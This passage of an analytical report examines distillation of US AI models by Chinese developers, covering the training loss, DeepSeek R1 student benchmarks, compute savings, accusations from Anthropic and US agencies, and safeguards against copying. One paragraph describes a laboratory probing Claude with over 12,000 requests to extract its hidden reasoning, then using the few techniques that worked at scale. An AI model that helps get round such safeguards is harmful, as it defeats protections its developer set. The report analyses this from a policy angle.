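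A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one. In the strict form of distillation, the student sees all these probabilities. If the teacher gives word w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training reduces this sum over all words:

−Σ p(w) × log q(w)

The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A customer usually sees only the word the teacher outputs, so the student has to train on −log q(w) for that word. Over many answers, the average of this loss approaches the same sum. If the teacher outputs "yes" 70 per cent of the time, a thousand answers will contain about 700 yeses, though a single answer can't show the rate. A rival can therefore learn the same behaviour from plain text, but it needs more answers than it would if it could see the probabilities.

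The student acquires the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of task that the questions covered. Its developer gets no training code, data or record of failed experiments, and has to work out its own method to go beyond the teacher. Ho points out in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* that reasoning well across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error. Followers will probably still have to build the practice tasks and pay for that training.

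However, distillation may make this training easier. As Forethought noted, reinforcement learning can reward a model only for tasks it sometimes completes, and a student that has copied a good teacher can complete more tasks.

Copying a machine during the Cold War was laborious, and the copy could soon be out of date. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Soviet engineers dismantled one and built a copy, the Tu-4, which first flew in 1947. They didn't have the factories that made the B-29, so they had to work out how to make each part. By the early 1950s, jet fighters were shooting down B-29s over Korea. Soviet computer makers later copied the design of IBM's System/360, but their first machines appeared after IBM had moved on to its successor.

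In distillation, the teacher model produces the training material, so the copier skips most of that work and can start again as soon as a better model goes on sale. The copier still has to wait for the original, as the Soviet engineers did.

### What copied answers are worth

The best public data come from DeepSeek, which copied its own reasoning model, R1. It used R1's answers to train several smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. The scores below are for AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students; MATH, which consists of easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

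| Model | Weights used for each word | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored within ten points of R1 on every test, although R1 has 671 billion weights in total. The smallest lacked most of R1's skill at hard mathematics and scored only nine points above guessing on GPQA. A rival therefore can't fit a frontier model's skills into a tiny one. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundredth the size of its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

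DeepSeek's paper on R1 also compared copying with learning from scratch. The company trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers, and the model scored 47 per cent on AIME. The student model of the same size, trained on R1's answers, scored 72.6 per cent.

It is harder to work out how much compute such results save. By Ho's reading, the students needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less than those with the same MATH score. A gain that varies so much between two tests is weak evidence about general ability. Students may also be better at tests than at other work, because their developers choose the questions.

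Ho therefore looked for broader comparisons. Olmo 3, an openly developed model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it can account for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though the small models are much worse at recalling facts. From this admittedly patchy evidence, Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

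That would still help a follower a lot. In the earlier illustrative model, where the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute is a year behind. A threefold saving would cut its lag to about six months.

DeepSeek's researchers seem to have reached a similar estimate. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), they calculated in October that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they could no longer distil American models at all. In the same illustrative model, those extra three to six months correspond to a saving of about 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold. The report is second-hand and gives no method. Ahmed's warning of a nine-month lag, published a day later, may come from the same estimate, so it adds little evidence.

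### The accusations

Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of getting access anyway, through resellers that ran large networks of false accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and the model's reply:

- MiniMax had over 13 million, mostly about writing code and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during this campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.
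- Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on similar skills and on understanding images. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- DeepSeek had over 150,000. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade answers against a marking scheme, which can guide reinforcement learning.

These numbers cover very different amounts of text, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on R1's skills. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it collected only a little over 1 billion. Claude's help with grading could still have been valuable, since a grade takes few tokens.

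The alleged campaigns then grew. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts. By September the suspected total was close to 200 million exchanges, according to The News International. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) said the company had disrupted attacks by seven Chinese laboratories since February. Some had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. Others had secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and kept the replies.

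Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports chip controls, so it has an interest in this account of how they caught up. It says it identified the three developers in the February post with high confidence from network addresses and account data, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. But the post does not include the records an outsider would need to check this. The US government agrees with Anthropic. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six Chinese developers and calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". China's commerce ministry replied that the American charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

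Even if accurate, the counts measure how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but that does not prove that these companies' models improved.

Reuters instead relied on Chinese sources, reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The results appear in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba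 engineer said the method appeals to a company short of compute because it can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

The review shows that Chinese researchers routinely distil American models and often say so in print. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because many of the projects trained small models for narrow jobs. Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but that it does not specifically tell companies in government documents to copy American models.

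### Is distillation the main reason China keeps up?

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's protects the reputation of the chip controls and the other protects that of Chinese engineers.

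Chinese companies have not clearly narrowed the gap since 2023, but they have kept pace with much less compute. Ho's estimate suggests that distillation explains a good part of how they did this, but not all of it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4 with probably less than a fiftieth of the training compute. If distillation reduced the compute Moonshot needed by a factor of six, its other methods or inefficiency at xAI would have to account for the remaining factor of more than eight.

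Some Chinese developers may also be moving away from distillation. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as correcting Moonshot's earlier reliance on distillation and reinforcement learning by putting much more of the effort into pre-training. It also reports that ByteDance's leaders have said internally that they will not distil. If ByteDance keeps that promise and its models stay as close to the frontier as its rivals' do, the American official is probably wrong.

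### Safeguards and ways around them

American developers have made their models harder to copy, and it seems to be working. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The new rule on rented chips could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

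This is one anonymous account of one late model, and large models are often late for several reasons. But Moonshot has reportedly had similar trouble. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed the company's work, and that it had started using Google's and Meta's models instead. One seller's restrictions therefore do little if another seller has a model nearly as good and guards it less carefully.

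Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion weights. If so, an obstacle to copying may have pushed Z.ai to develop its own idea, much as Cunningham and colleagues suggested that a shortage of chips might lead researchers to different techniques. But the claim comes from Z.ai itself, and a design can reuse the same weights several times for each word, which saves more memory than computation. Z.ai also built GLM-5.4 on an existing model, which may already contain skills copied from American models.

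Hiding a model's reasoning is another safeguard that rivals try to defeat. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Because a distiller needs only one working technique, a seller that blocks most of them is still vulnerable.

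The surest way to prevent distillation is not to sell the model. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Anthropic may have missed some attempts, but a rival without an account has few ways to collect the outputs that distillation requires.

### Is restricting access a kind of know-how denial?

Most restrictions on access are closer to hardware denial than to know-how denial, because they withhold a tool that a rival would use to make its own product. Distilling a model doesn't teach the rival how the seller built it. Hiding the model's reasoning is a borderline case, because the hidden text shows how the model approaches a problem, which is know-how about the problem, but reveals little about how the developer trained the model.

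The older record is misleading on distillation. Bucy's task force worried much more about teaching than about products, but a model on sale can be used to teach another model. A government that followed the task force's advice would leave this channel open, as China's draft controls do by exempting access through a programming interface.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, but distillation itself is legal and common, as AsiaOne notes. When American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July 2026, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

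A seller loses very little revenue by turning away distillers. Anthropic's list price for answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is $15 per million tokens. At that price, MiniMax's 100 billion tokens would have brought in about $1.5 million, a trivial sum compared with what Anthropic spends on compute.

The greater harm comes from turning away or inconveniencing honest customers. Anthropic gives up whatever it could have earned in China, an amount nobody has published. Stricter identity checks put some buyers off, and a business that sends thousands of similar requests for ordinary reasons can look like a distiller. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes its answers harder for customers to check. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make answers less useful for training without making them worse for legitimate users. It is unclear how far that is possible, because the qualities that make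 an answer useful to a customer also make it useful for training.

Keeping the best model off the market is far more expensive, because the seller loses revenue that would have paid for its next model. As with costly security, a company has little reason to do this alone, since the rival can copy from any competitor that keeps selling.

The case for doing so is strongest if American developers ever slow down on purpose. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that people planning such a slowdown should ask how the gap would change during it. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, and singles out distillation within the derived part because it plausibly matters a great deal and is relatively easy to fix. Distillation can take a student model roughly as far as the best model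 on sale, so a slowdown would give Chinese developers time to copy everything already available. After that, they would need their own discoveries to go further.

Blocking access to American models would not undo past copying. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have released the weights of models that may have learned skills from Claude or GPT, and any developer can download one and train another model on its outputs.
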